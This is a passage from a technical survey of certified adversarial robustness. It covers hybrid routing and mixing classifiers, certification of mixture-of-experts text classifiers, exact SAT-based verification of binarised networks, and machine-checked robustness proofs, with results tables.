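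Suppose the selector sends 30 of 100 test images to the certification network, which classifies 27 correctly. Both proofs succeed for 24 of these, and at least one proof fails for the other three. The remaining 70 images go to the core network, which classifies 66 correctly. Standard accuracy is (27 + 66)/100 = 93%, and certified accuracy is 24%. The core network's 66 correct answers don't count towards certified accuracy, although some may be robust.

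When the system is in use, nobody knows the correct class, but the proofs can still show that the answer is stable. If both proofs succeed for the image the system receives, every image within ε of it gets the same answer. That includes the original image if an attacker changed it by at most ε, so the user knows that such an attack did not alter the answer, although the answer may still be wrong.

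### Accuracy gained and certificates lost

On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of ε = 2/255, Mueller and colleagues reached a standard accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5%. They describe this as the first combination of high standard accuracy with non-trivial certified robustness at that radius. Single networks with certified training reach much higher certified accuracy at this radius, up to 66.04% among those described earlier. Mueller and colleagues used a different certification network from the one that reached 66.04%, so the difference does not measure how much the selector lowered certified accuracy.

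The two proofs imply, however, that the pair's certified accuracy cannot exceed the certification network's unless the core network has certificates of its own. Without them, the certification network alone would certify every image that the pair certifies. In the example, it would certify at least 24 of the 100 images, and probably some of the 70 that it never received. The pair does gain certificates compared with the core network alone. Its true robustness could also exceed the certification network's if the core network is robust on images that the certification network misclassifies, but no proof covers those images.

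Horváth and colleagues measured the trade-off on ImageNet with ACES, a version of the architecture based on randomised smoothing. ACES smooths the selector and the certification network, and runs the core network once on the image without added noise. If the selector clearly chooses the certification network, the certified radius is the smaller of the selector's and the certification network's. If it clearly chooses the core network, the certified radius is zero. If the selector's vote is too close, ACES answers only when both networks agree. Smoothing the whole system, as CARE does, would avoid a separate proof for the selector, but the core network would then have to classify noisy images and would lose the accuracy for which it was chosen.

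The table shows results at σ = 0.5 for ℓ2 perturbations. The selector uses entropy, and a higher threshold sends more images to the certification network. At a threshold of 0.0 the core network classifies every image, and at 1.0 the certification network does.

| Entropy threshold | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 | Provably sent to certification network, radius 1.0 |
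|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 97.4% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100.0% |

No setting certifies more images than the certification network alone, but a small loss in certified accuracy can bring a much larger gain in standard accuracy. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 reduces certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 3.0 points and raises standard accuracy by 11.6 points. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces certified accuracy by 14.0 points and raises standard accuracy by 22.8.

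A selector that picks a network at random, ignoring the image, is a useful baseline because an attacker cannot influence it. To reach a standard accuracy of 80.0%, it could send only about 13% of images to the certification network, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 would be about 5.5%. The entropy selector achieves 28.2%, so most of the benefit comes from recognising which images the certification network can certify correctly. At this threshold, 31.8% of images are provably still sent to the certification network under any perturbation up to radius 1.0, and that network certifies the correct class for almost 90% of them.

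The pair can also outperform a single network with a different trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With a certification network smoothed at σ = 1.0, ACES matched the average certified radius of a single network smoothed at σ = 0.5, and its standard accuracy was 15.8 points higher. Part of this gain comes from ACES's core network, an EfficientNet-B7, which is stronger than the single network's ResNet-50. With a ResNet-50 core, ACES kept a smaller advantage. Models with the same average radius may also differ in how their radii are distributed, since a model can have large radii for a few images and none for many others.

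According to Horváth and colleagues, a separate selection network is a much better selector than entropy with deterministic verifiers, while entropy works better under smoothing. The entropy threshold is also easy to tune, because changing it does not require running the certification or core network again.

### Averaging the two classifiers

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, avoid the selector by averaging the class probabilities of an accurate classifier g and a robust classifier h. The score of class i is

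(1 − α) gᵢ(x) + α hᵢ(x),

where α is the weight of the robust classifier. Both classifiers can come ready-trained.

The certificate holds for any g. In the worst case, an attack makes g assign probability 1 to a rival class and 0 to the correct class, which lowers the mixture's margin by 1 − α. The robust classifier h contributes α times its own margin. The mixture's prediction is therefore safe if h's probability margin stays above (1 − α)/α throughout the perturbation set. The required margin is 0.25 at α = 0.8 and 0.67 at α = 0.6. At α = 0.5 it is 1, which h can reach only by assigning probability 1 to the correct class. For α below 0.5, no certificate is possible.

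If h is a smoothed classifier with probabilities p for its top class and q for the runner-up, the certified ℓ2 radius of the mixture is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(αp) − Φ⁻¹(αq + 1 − α)).

In the earlier smoothing example (σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1), mixing with α = 0.8 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.29. Even if h were completely certain, the mixture's radius could not exceed 0.42 at these settings. Bai and colleagues also derive a radius for any norm in which h has known Lipschitz constants. It is the smallest value, over all rival classes i, of

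(h_y(x) − hᵢ(x) − (1 − α)/α) / (L_y + Lᵢ),

where y is h's predicted class and L_y and Lᵢ are the Lipschitz constants of the two probabilities.

As with routing, the mixture can be certified only on inputs where h is already robust, and h must now be robust with a margin. The mixture gains standard accuracy because robust classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. In an experiment with two ResNet-18 networks, the average gap between the top two probabilities was 0.434 when the robust network misclassified an unperturbed image and 0.982 when the accurate network was right. The accurate network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes even with less than half of the weight. Under attack, the robust network's correct predictions still had an average gap of 0.768, so they could often outweigh the accurate network's predictions. These figures describe behaviour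 under one attack and do not certify robustness.

Bai and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of mixtures and single smoothed networks on CIFAR-10. In each mixture, they combined a heavily smoothed network with an accurate one and chose α so that the mixture's standard accuracy matched that of a less heavily smoothed network. When they used the Lipschitz radius for both, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. The single network could certify more images with the tighter smoothing radius, so part of the mixture's apparent advantage came from using a loose certificate. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed networks are often correct but with low confidence under large perturbations, which makes them poorly suited to mixing.

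*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) reports that adjusting α and σ together gave mixtures much larger certified radii than a single smoothed network with the same standard accuracy. However, α and σ were adjusted separately for each radius, so a single mixture may not achieve the whole curve. The certificate does not depend on g, so the paper recommends using the most accurate model available as g, which allows a larger α at the same standard accuracy.

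Both routing and mixing rely on a single robust component. In a conventional ensemble, every member helps classify every input, so the ensemble may be robust on inputs where no single member is. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains the members to differ from one another and reports higher certified ℓ2 robustness than single models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

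### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

The mixture developed from a hybrid of a network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. The nearest-neighbour classifier is simple to certify. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. A perturbation can change each distance by at most the perturbation's length, so no perturbation shorter than (b − a)/2 can change the label.

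Anderson and Sojoudi's locally biased smoothing (2022) uses this classifier to correct a two-class network. If the network's score g(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, the corrected score is

g(x) + γ · o(x) · ‖∇g(x)‖*,

where o(x) is +1 or −1 according to the nearest neighbour's label, γ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how fast g can change per unit of perturbation. The effect is roughly that of moving the input a distance γ towards the nearest neighbour's class before the network scores it.

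An end-to-end certificate has to cover both parts. If g is linear and both parts predict the correct class, the correction adds γ to the network's own radius, as long as the nearest neighbour's label cannot change within this larger radius. For example, if the network's radius is 0.3, γ is 0.5 and the nearest-neighbour radius is 1.5, the hybrid is robust up to 0.8, which is more than the network alone but less than the nearest-neighbour classifier. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, so the proof must also bound the gradient's size across the perturbation set.

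The nearest-neighbour classifier's low accuracy limits the method. Bai and colleagues give its accuracy as around 35% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, whereas an adversarially trained network can reach 50% under attack. They therefore replaced the classifier with a robust network and extended the method to more than two classes.

Decision trees are also easy to certify by themselves. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certifies ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test, and uses no neural network. The method calculates the effect of random noise on the ensemble exactly, so the certificates hold with certainty instead of high probability, and they can cover numerical and categorical features together.

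If a decision tree chose between networks, the certificate would have to cover every leaf that a perturbed input can reach. Suppose the tree tests whether a feature exceeds 0.5, the feature's value is 0.55 and ε is 0.1. A perturbed input can reach both branches, so the certificate must cover the networks at both leaves. If the tree received a network's outputs, the verifier would first bound those outputs, then find every leaf consistent with the bounds and check that all of them give the same class.

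### Routing inside language models

Mixture-of-experts language models contain many selectors, called routers, one in each mixture layer. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the layer's subnetworks, called experts. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to certify text classification by such models when an attacker can replace a limited number of words.

Wang and colleagues' method smooths the model by masking random words. For each layer, it looks for a pool of experts that should still contain the main choices after the attack. It then restricts the model to these pools, certifies the restricted model's answer, and takes the smallest of all the radii. Requiring the experts to stay exactly the same was too strict and certified no inputs in the test they report.

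The experiments tested three models on 100 texts per dataset, at 90% confidence. On SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset, attacks broke 33% to 39% of the certificates from two existing smoothing methods, and 0% to 12% of those from CertMoE. CertMoE also certified far fewer texts, 22% to 64% compared with 86% to 96% for the existing methods. On AGNews, a dataset of news topics, attacks still broke 17% of CertMoE's certificates in the worst case, almost the same share as without CertMoE.

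Wang and colleagues attribute the broken certificates to routing, but this is doubtful. Randomised smoothing applies to any function from inputs to labels, including a network with routers, whichever experts it uses. A more likely cause is a constant in the radius calculation, which represents how often the model predicts a given class when a masked copy keeps at least one changed word. This frequency depends on words the attacker has not yet chosen, so sampling the original text cannot bound it. Setting the constant to 1 would be safe but would shrink the radius.

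CertMoE estimates similar constants, and its routing proof has a further gap. The proof concerns the pool of experts chosen most often across all tokens and masked copies, but the model chooses experts separately for each token. A token can therefore use an expert outside the pool, and the model restricted to the pool may then give a different answer from the original.

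## Binarised networks built for exact verification

The hybrid models above leave the design of their neural networks largely unchanged, but binarisation restricts every weight to +1 or −1, or 0 in sparse versions, and every hidden neuron to one of two output values. Engineers developed binarised networks for small devices, because each weight needs only one bit of memory and fast bit operations replace most of the arithmetic. These networks also suit exact proofs, because a function from bits to bits is equivalent to a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula, can therefore search for an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the proof certifies the input. The solver works only with whole numbers, so it avoids the rounding errors that can invalidate proofs about ordinary networks.

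Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) published the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, but it worked only for small networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, combined a faster solver with training methods that produce networks the solver can handle. Their system, EEV, gave the first exact ℓ∞ results for convolutional binarised networks. It ran hundreds of times faster than a complete verifier did on real-valued networks of the same layout. However, the binarised networks were less accurate, and binarisation does not seem to have made them more robust.

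### From a neuron to a cardinality constraint

A binarised neuron adds up its weighted inputs, rescales and shifts the sum by constants that stay fixed after training, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose a neuron has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights 1, −1 and 1, and outputs 1 when

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 ≥ 0.

The negation of x₂, written not-x₂, equals 1 − x₂, so −x₂ can be replaced by not-x₂ − 1. The condition becomes x₁ + not-x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5. The left side is always a whole number, so rounding 1.5 up to 2 changes nothing, and the neuron's output is

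y = (x₁ + not-x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2).

The neuron is on exactly when at least two of the three terms are true. Each term is a literal, meaning a Boolean variable or its negation. A condition on how many literals are true is called a cardinality constraint. The same steps work for a neuron of any size. A weight of 1 contributes the input, a weight of −1 contributes its negation, and a weight of 0 contributes nothing. All the real-valued constants combine into one whole-number bound. If the rescaling factor is negative, "at least" becomes "at most".

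The last layer produces numerical scores instead of bits. If the rescaling factor is the same for every class, as in Jia and Rinard's networks, the condition that a rival class outscores the correct one is again a cardinality constraint. The complete formula combines the constraints for all neurons with a description of the allowed inputs and the condition that at least one rival class outscores the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example. The formula keeps all information about neurons that share inputs, whereas interval bounds lose some of it.

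Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, each a list of literals of which at least one must be true. Narodytska and colleagues therefore translated each constraint into clauses with a sequential counter. It introduces extra variables r(i, j), each meaning "at least j of the first i literals are true". r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and literal i is also true. A constraint with n literals and bound b needs roughly n × b extra variables, which makes the formulas large. For a fully connected network with one layer of 200 neurons and three of 100 before the output, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

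With 300 seconds per image, the solver either proved robustness or found an adversarial example for 180 of 200 MNIST images when each pixel could change by one brightness level, and for 191 when it could change by five. Adversarial examples are easier to find when larger changes are allowed. On a harder version of MNIST with photographs behind the digits, the solver proved robustness for 138 of 200 images at one level but for only three at five levels. Five levels correspond to an ε of about 0.02, whereas work on ordinary networks typically tests MNIST at 0.1 or more.

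### Rounding the input

Narodytska and colleagues' network first reduced every pixel to a single bit. EEV keeps more detail by rounding each pixel value to the nearest multiple of a step size s. Jia and Rinard set s slightly above twice the largest ε in their experiments, which gave 0.61 on MNIST and 0.064, or about 16.3 brightness levels, on CIFAR-10. An attacker can change a pixel's value within a range 2ε wide. This range is narrower than one step, so it contains at most one point where the rounded value changes. Each pixel therefore has at most two possible rounded values, and one Boolean variable can represent the attacker's choice.

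Rounding also affects robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, an attacker can move a pixel by two levels in either direction, while the rounding thresholds are 16.3 levels apart. If pixel values were spread evenly, only about a quarter of the pixels could cross a threshold, and changes to the rest would have no effect. But a pixel that does cross a threshold moves by a full step, about eight times the two levels the attacker can move it.

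On MNIST the lowest threshold is 0.305. A completely black pixel has the value 0 and can rise only to 0.3 at the largest radius tested, so it always rounds to 0. Most of a handwritten-digit image is black, so some of the robustness on MNIST must come from the rounding, which would work equally well in front of a real-valued network. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in models that replace arithmetic with table look-ups. Perturbations that cross no threshold do not change the classifier's output, but this does not guarantee robustness in general.

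### Propagation inside the solver

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses the value of one variable and then works out which other values follow, a step called propagation. If two of these values contradict each other, it identifies the guesses responsible, adds a clause that rules out their combination, and backtracks. The solver needs fewer guesses when it can infer more from each one.

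In the example y = (x₁ + not-x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2), it can make four kinds of inference:

- if y is true and one literal is false, the other two must be true;
- if y is false and one literal is true, the other two must be false;
- if two literals are true, y must be true;
- if two literals are false, y must be false.

If a constraint simply requires at least two of three literals to be true, then once one is false, the solver can infer that the other two are true. In a binarised network, however, nearly every constraint defines a neuron's output, y, which is usually unknown. While y is unknown, the solver can infer nothing from one false literal, so it may have to make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a major obstacle.

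Jia and Rinard extended the MiniSat solver to handle cardinality constraints directly. Their version, MiniSatCS, keeps a running count of the true and false literals in each constraint and makes an inference as soon as the counts allow it. A neuron then needs one constraint instead of thousands of clauses. On a small MNIST network, MiniSatCS took 0.002 seconds per image on average, while MiniSat with sequential counters took 2.2 seconds.

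MiniSatCS's advantage over other available solvers was sometimes smaller. RoundingSat, which works directly with weighted sums of Boolean variables, took 0.048 seconds on the same network. MiniSatCS had a shorter mean solving time than RoundingSat in all twelve comparisons on convolutional networks, including this one, by factors of 1.4 to about 86. On a fully connected MNIST network, Jia and Rinard report that it was several orders of magnitude faster than the other solvers they tested, including RoundingSat. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) asked them to withdraw a claim to be the first to handle such constraints natively, because other kinds of solver already did so.

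### BinMask and balanced sparsity

The largest speed-ups came from changing the networks. A zero weight removes a literal from a constraint, so sparse networks are easier to verify. Narodytska and colleagues had made their 2020 networks sparse by ternary quantisation, which sets a weight to zero if its underlying real value is smaller than a threshold. In convolutional networks, this removes most weights from the large fully connected layers but leaves the convolutional layers dense. Dense convolutional layers are especially hard to verify because they apply the same filter at many positions in the image, so each remaining weight appears in many constraints.

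Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight w a second trainable number m, called its mask. The network uses the sign of w (+1 or −1) if m is at least 0, and zero otherwise. All masks start out positive, and a penalty lowers them during training, so weights that contribute little tend to become zero. This lets the network learn a weight's sign separately from whether to keep the weight.

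The table compares the two methods on the smaller of two convolutional networks, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Neither version had adversarial training. The solving times and certified accuracies are for 40 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, with a limit of one hour each.

| | Ternary quantisation | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights, whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights, layer by layer | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% |
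| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Images undecided | 15% | 0% |
| Standard accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Certified accuracy | 0% | 52% |

The overall sparsity is almost the same because the third layer contains most of the weights. The mean of 756 seconds is an underestimate because 15% of the images reached the time limit. BinMask seems to have made the network more robust as well as easier to verify. The solver settled 85% of the images for the ternary network and certified none of them, whereas it certified about half for the BinMask network. This is a small sample, with only one training run for each method.

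BinMask alone was not enough to verify most images on the larger network, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Without adversarial training, the mean solving time on MNIST was 2,595 seconds with BinMask and 2,522 seconds with ternary quantisation, and about 70% of the images remained undecided with either method.

### Penalising large cardinality bounds

The remaining difficulty was the size of the constraints' bounds, which averaged 119 per neuron in that BinMask network. EEV writes each cardinality constraint as "at most b of the n literals are true", which is always possible by negating literals. A small b helps the solver because b + 1 true literals are enough to infer that the neuron's condition fails. It also makes the outcome more predictable. If 100 literals are each independently true half the time, "at most 50 are true" holds roughly half the time, while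 "at most 5 are true" almost never holds.

Jia and Rinard therefore added to the training loss a penalty of η × max(b − 5, 0) for each neuron, where η sets the penalty's strength. They call this cardinality bound decay. The table shows its effect on the larger network after adversarial training. Solving times are again means over 40 images.

| Test | η | Mean bound | Solving time | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy |
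|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 89.23% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 87.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% | 15.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% | 24.69% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced standard accuracy by more than a third but made the network more robust. Without the penalty, the solver reached a decision on 95% of the 40 images and certified none. With it, certified accuracy on the full test set was 20.08%. On MNIST, certified accuracy with the penalty was 72.48%, but the penalty's effect is harder to judge because the solver left 65% of the images undecided without it.

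A weaker penalty might have been a better choice on CIFAR-10. With η = 0.00001, standard accuracy was 40.80%, certified accuracy was 19.28%, and solving took only 0.010 seconds on average. Increasing η to 0.0005 raised certified accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered standard accuracy by 5.6 points.

### Gradients that hide fragility

Adversarial training needs a gradient to show which changes to the input increase the loss. A binarised neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at one point and is flat everywhere else, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual workaround is to treat the jump as a gradual slope, but only when computing gradients. One common version, called hard tanh, passes the gradient back unchanged if the neuron's rescaled sum lies between −1 and 1, and sets it to zero otherwise.

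Jia and Rinard found that networks trained in this way were much more robust to PGD than to the exact verifier. They replaced the hard tanh gradient rule with adaptive gradient cancelling, which multiplies the gradient by 1 − tanh²(αr), a factor that falls off smoothly. For r = 1.5, hard tanh passes back nothing, while the new rule with α = 1 passes back 18% of the gradient. At the start of each training epoch, the program picks the α that makes the attack most successful. In another version, the verifier supplied adversarial examples during the last ten epochs for images on which the attack had failed. The results below are for the larger network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and each attack uses the same gradient rule as the training.

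| Gradient rule | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Tanh (α = 1) | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Adaptive | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adaptive, with examples from the verifier | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

The verifier is complete and reached an answer in all these cases, so certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy. With hard tanh, about half of the images that were still correctly classified after the attack had an adversarial example that the attack missed. Weak gradients produce poor adversarial examples for training, and they also make the attack used in evaluation miss the resulting fragility. The adaptive rule raised accuracy under attack by only 1.9 points over hard tanh, but it raised true robust accuracy by 9.0 points.

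Attack accuracy can be misleading. On MNIST, Jia and Rinard trained one copy of the larger network for ε = 0.1 and another for ε = 0.3, and tested both at 0.3. The two networks had almost equal attack accuracy, at 86.98% and 87.90%, but their certified accuracies were 40.14% and 77.59%. The verifier left almost no images undecided, so the second network was far more robust, even though similar attack accuracy usually suggests that only the proof has improved.

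### Does binarisation make a network robust?

Early experiments suggested that binarisation might make networks more robust to attack. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) attacked MNIST networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. Without adversarial training, the largest ordinary network kept 17% accuracy at ε = 0.3, while its binarised counterpart kept 78%. When they added a small learned scaling factor to the binarised network, its accuracy fell to 16% and the advantage disappeared. Galloway and colleagues warned that the version without scaling could mask its gradients and give a false sense of security.

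The scaling matters because a binarised layer adds up many terms of equal size, so the final scores can be far apart. The standard loss converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which compares their exponentials. If the correct class leads each of nine rivals by 40 points, its probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the loss is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing every score by 10 leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but lowers the probability to about 0.86, which gives a usable gradient.

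*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) built this rescaling into the attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an image classifier with binarised weights and activations was 78.01% accurate under ordinary PGD. Restarting the attack from 20 random points lowered this to 59.26%, and rescaling the scores lowered it to 0.01%. There had been signs that ordinary PGD was unreliable here, since more steps did not help it and adversarial images made for a separate real-valued network worked better than those made for the binarised network itself.

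After adversarial training, the real-valued network in this study kept 47.17% accuracy under the strongest attack, and three versions with binarised weights kept between 39.34% and 42.14%. These figures are only upper bounds on true robust accuracy, but there is no sign in them of an advantage for binarisation. Gradient masking also depends on the network's design. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masked gradients in ImageNet networks with real-valued first and last layers and extra scaling factors, and ordinary attacks defeated these networks completely.

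EEV's exact results are consistent with this. For the smaller network without adversarial training, the solver reached a definite answer on all 40 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255 and certified none, with either sparsification method. The 52% on MNIST in the BinMask comparison is better, but rounding the input probably accounts for part of it.

### Speed and accuracy against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard mainly compare their binarised networks with the ReLU networks from Xiao and colleagues' 2018 work, which were trained to have more stable neurons. The two sets of networks have the same layouts except for the binarisation. Each solver run had a limit of 120 seconds, and EEV reached an answer for every image. The times are means per image and include building the problem for the solver.

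| Test and network | Certified, binarised | Certified, real-valued | Undecided, real-valued | Standard, binarised | Standard, real-valued | Time, binarised | Time, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1, small | 89.29% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 97.44% | 98.68% | 0.016 s | 5.5 s |
| MNIST 0.1, large | 91.68% | 95.6% | 0% | 97.46% | 98.95% | 0.112 s | 157 s |
| MNIST 0.3, small | 66.42% | 80.68% | 1.02% | 94.31% | 97.33% | 0.015 s | 7.1 s |
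| MNIST 0.3, large | 77.59% | 59.6% | 24.1% | 96.36% | 97.54% | 0.118 s | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, small | 26.13% | 45.93% | 1.86% | 46.58% | 61.12% | 0.027 s | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, large | 30.49% | 41.4% | 9.6% | 47.35% | 61.41% | 0.175 s | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, small | 18.93% | 20.27% | 2.47% | 37.75% | 40.45% | 0.033 s | 61 s |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, large | 22.55% | 19.8% | 5.4% | 35.00% | 42.81% | 0.178 s | 422 s |

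EEV was between 338 and 2,441 times faster for the same layout. The figures for the real-valued networks come from Xiao and colleagues' paper, and those for the large ones cover only the first 1,000 test images. Different computers may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred.

Jia and Rinard describe the certified accuracy as comparable in most cases, but this overstates the result, since the real-valued network has the higher figure in six of the eight rows. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best binarised network certifies 30.49% of images and the best real-valued one 45.93%. The binarised network therefore certifies a third fewer images, and its standard accuracy is about 14 points lower. At 8/255, the best binarised network certifies more images than the best real-valued one (22.55% against 20.27%), but its standard accuracy is 5.5 points lower. A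 NeurIPS reviewer also objected that the binarised networks were less accurate, sometimes significantly.

Even the two rows where the binarised network leads do not show that it is more robust. On MNIST at 0.3, the verifier left 24.1% of the images undecided for the large real-valued network. If all of them were robust, that network would reach 83.7%, above the binarised network's 77.59%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same calculation gives 25.2% for the large real-valued network and 22.74% for the small one, both above the binarised network's 22.55%. EEV's advantage in these rows may be due entirely to its verifier leaving fewer images undecided.

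A stronger baseline was also available. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had already used interval bounds to certify 44.12% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 31.56% at 8/255, so exact solving on binarised networks was not the only fast way to obtain certificates. The more recent networks mentioned earlier reach 66.04% and 40.06%, but they differ from EEV's in size and training, so comparing these figures does not isolate the effect of binarisation.

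EEV might do better with larger networks, as the same reviewer suggested. The large binarised network had higher certified accuracy than the small one in all four tests, by 2.4 to 11.2 points, although the training also differed. The solver still took less than 0.01 seconds per image. Building the formula took most of the 0.175 seconds at 2/255, and a verifier can reuse much of that work for other images.

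### An ensemble that can reject an input

A fast exact solver can also check more complicated properties. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large MNIST networks into an ensemble that rejects any input on which the two networks disagree. An attack succeeds only if a single perturbation makes both networks choose the same wrong class. This condition is easy to add to the Boolean formula because it combines the statements about which class wins in each network.

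At ε = 0.3, attacks could succeed on 33.58% of images against the small network, 22.41% against the large one and 17.21% against the ensemble. Solving time for the ensemble averaged 0.003 seconds per image. The ensemble's standard accuracy was 93.32%, lower than either network's alone, because it also rejects some unperturbed images.

For the other 82.79% of images, the proof guarantees that the ensemble never gives a wrong answer within the radius, but an attacker may still be able to force a rejection. The ensemble answers correctly throughout the perturbation set only if both networks do, so its certified accuracy in the usual sense cannot exceed the small network's 66.42%. Whether the ensemble is an improvement depends on how much harm a rejection does, which may be little if the system can pass difficult cases to a person but more if it must always act.

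### Later verifiers for binarised networks

More recent work uses other solving methods, often on small problems. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, describe the network with linear inequalities over integer variables, which makes it easy to switch between ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Their method works forward through the layers to find neurons whose output cannot change within the perturbation set, the binarised counterpart of stable neurons. Fixing the values of these neurons makes the problem smaller. The experiments use fully connected MNIST networks, the largest with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) turns verification into an energy-minimisation problem of the kind used in quantum-inspired computing, and some of its tests use MNIST digits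 shrunk to 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels.

EEV is fast, but its robustness guarantees depend on its solver, MiniSatCS, being free of bugs. An adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it, but a report that none exists cannot be checked this way. As Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, the standard proof format for SAT solvers does not support MiniSatCS's native constraints, so an independent program cannot check its certificates without further tools.

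## Machine-checked proofs and logic-gate networks

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver for binarised networks that writes a proof whenever it reports that no adversarial example exists. A separate program checks the proof line by line. If a bug leads the solver to a false conclusion, the checker rejects the proof, so a user has to trust only the checker. Yang and colleagues also proved the checker correct, down to its machine code.

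Testing a verifier gives weaker assurance than checking its proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a test for which Edoardo Manino translated 100 random Boolean formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small ReLU networks. The organisers know the right answer to each query in advance, so a wrong answer exposes a bug. But a verifier can pass all 100 queries and still fail on another network, whereas a checked proof confirms the answer to the user's own query.

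### What the proof contains

Take the neuron from the earlier example, y = (x₁ + not-x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2). Suppose that y must be false and that three clauses must also hold: "x₁ or not-x₂", "not-x₁ or x₃", and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". No assignment satisfies all of this, and a proof (simplified here from one by Yang and colleagues) needs six lines:

1. x₁ and x₃ are not both true, because y would then be true.
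2. Not-x₂ and x₃ are not both true, for the same reason.
3. x₃ is false. If it were true, lines 1 and 2 would make x₁ false and x₂ true, which breaks the first clause.
4. x₁ is false, because the second clause would otherwise make x₃ true.
5. x₂ is false, because of the first clause.
6. All three variables are false, which breaks the third clause.

The first two lines use the neuron directly. To check line 1, the checker assumes x₁ and x₃ are true, counts two true literals, and finds that this contradicts y being false. The standard proof format allows only clauses, so a proof in it must derive the same fact through the many helper variables that encode the neuron's count. For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, the native proof is far shorter.

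The solver also produces shorter explanations for its conflicts. If y is false, fewer than two of the literals may be true. When a larger neuron of this kind has ten true literals, the solver includes only two of them in its explanation, while MiniSatCS, the solver in EEV, includes all ten. A shorter explanation rules out more combinations at once. Without producing proofs, both solvers answered all 960 queries in a benchmark, but MiniSatCS took up to 309 seconds for a query and the new solver took at most 75.

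### Certified yes-or-no answers

The benchmark comes from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019). In it, a network is robust at an input if flipping at most a given number of input bits cannot change the prediction. If each bit is a pixel, a flip turns a pixel from black to white or back, whereas an ℓ∞ perturbation changes every pixel slightly. The results are therefore weak evidence about the radii in EEV's experiments. The networks vary in size, and Yang and colleagues do not list the sizes. They describe earlier satisfiability and counting methods as limited to toy networks with a few layers and hundreds of neurons, so the benchmark's networks are probably about that size.

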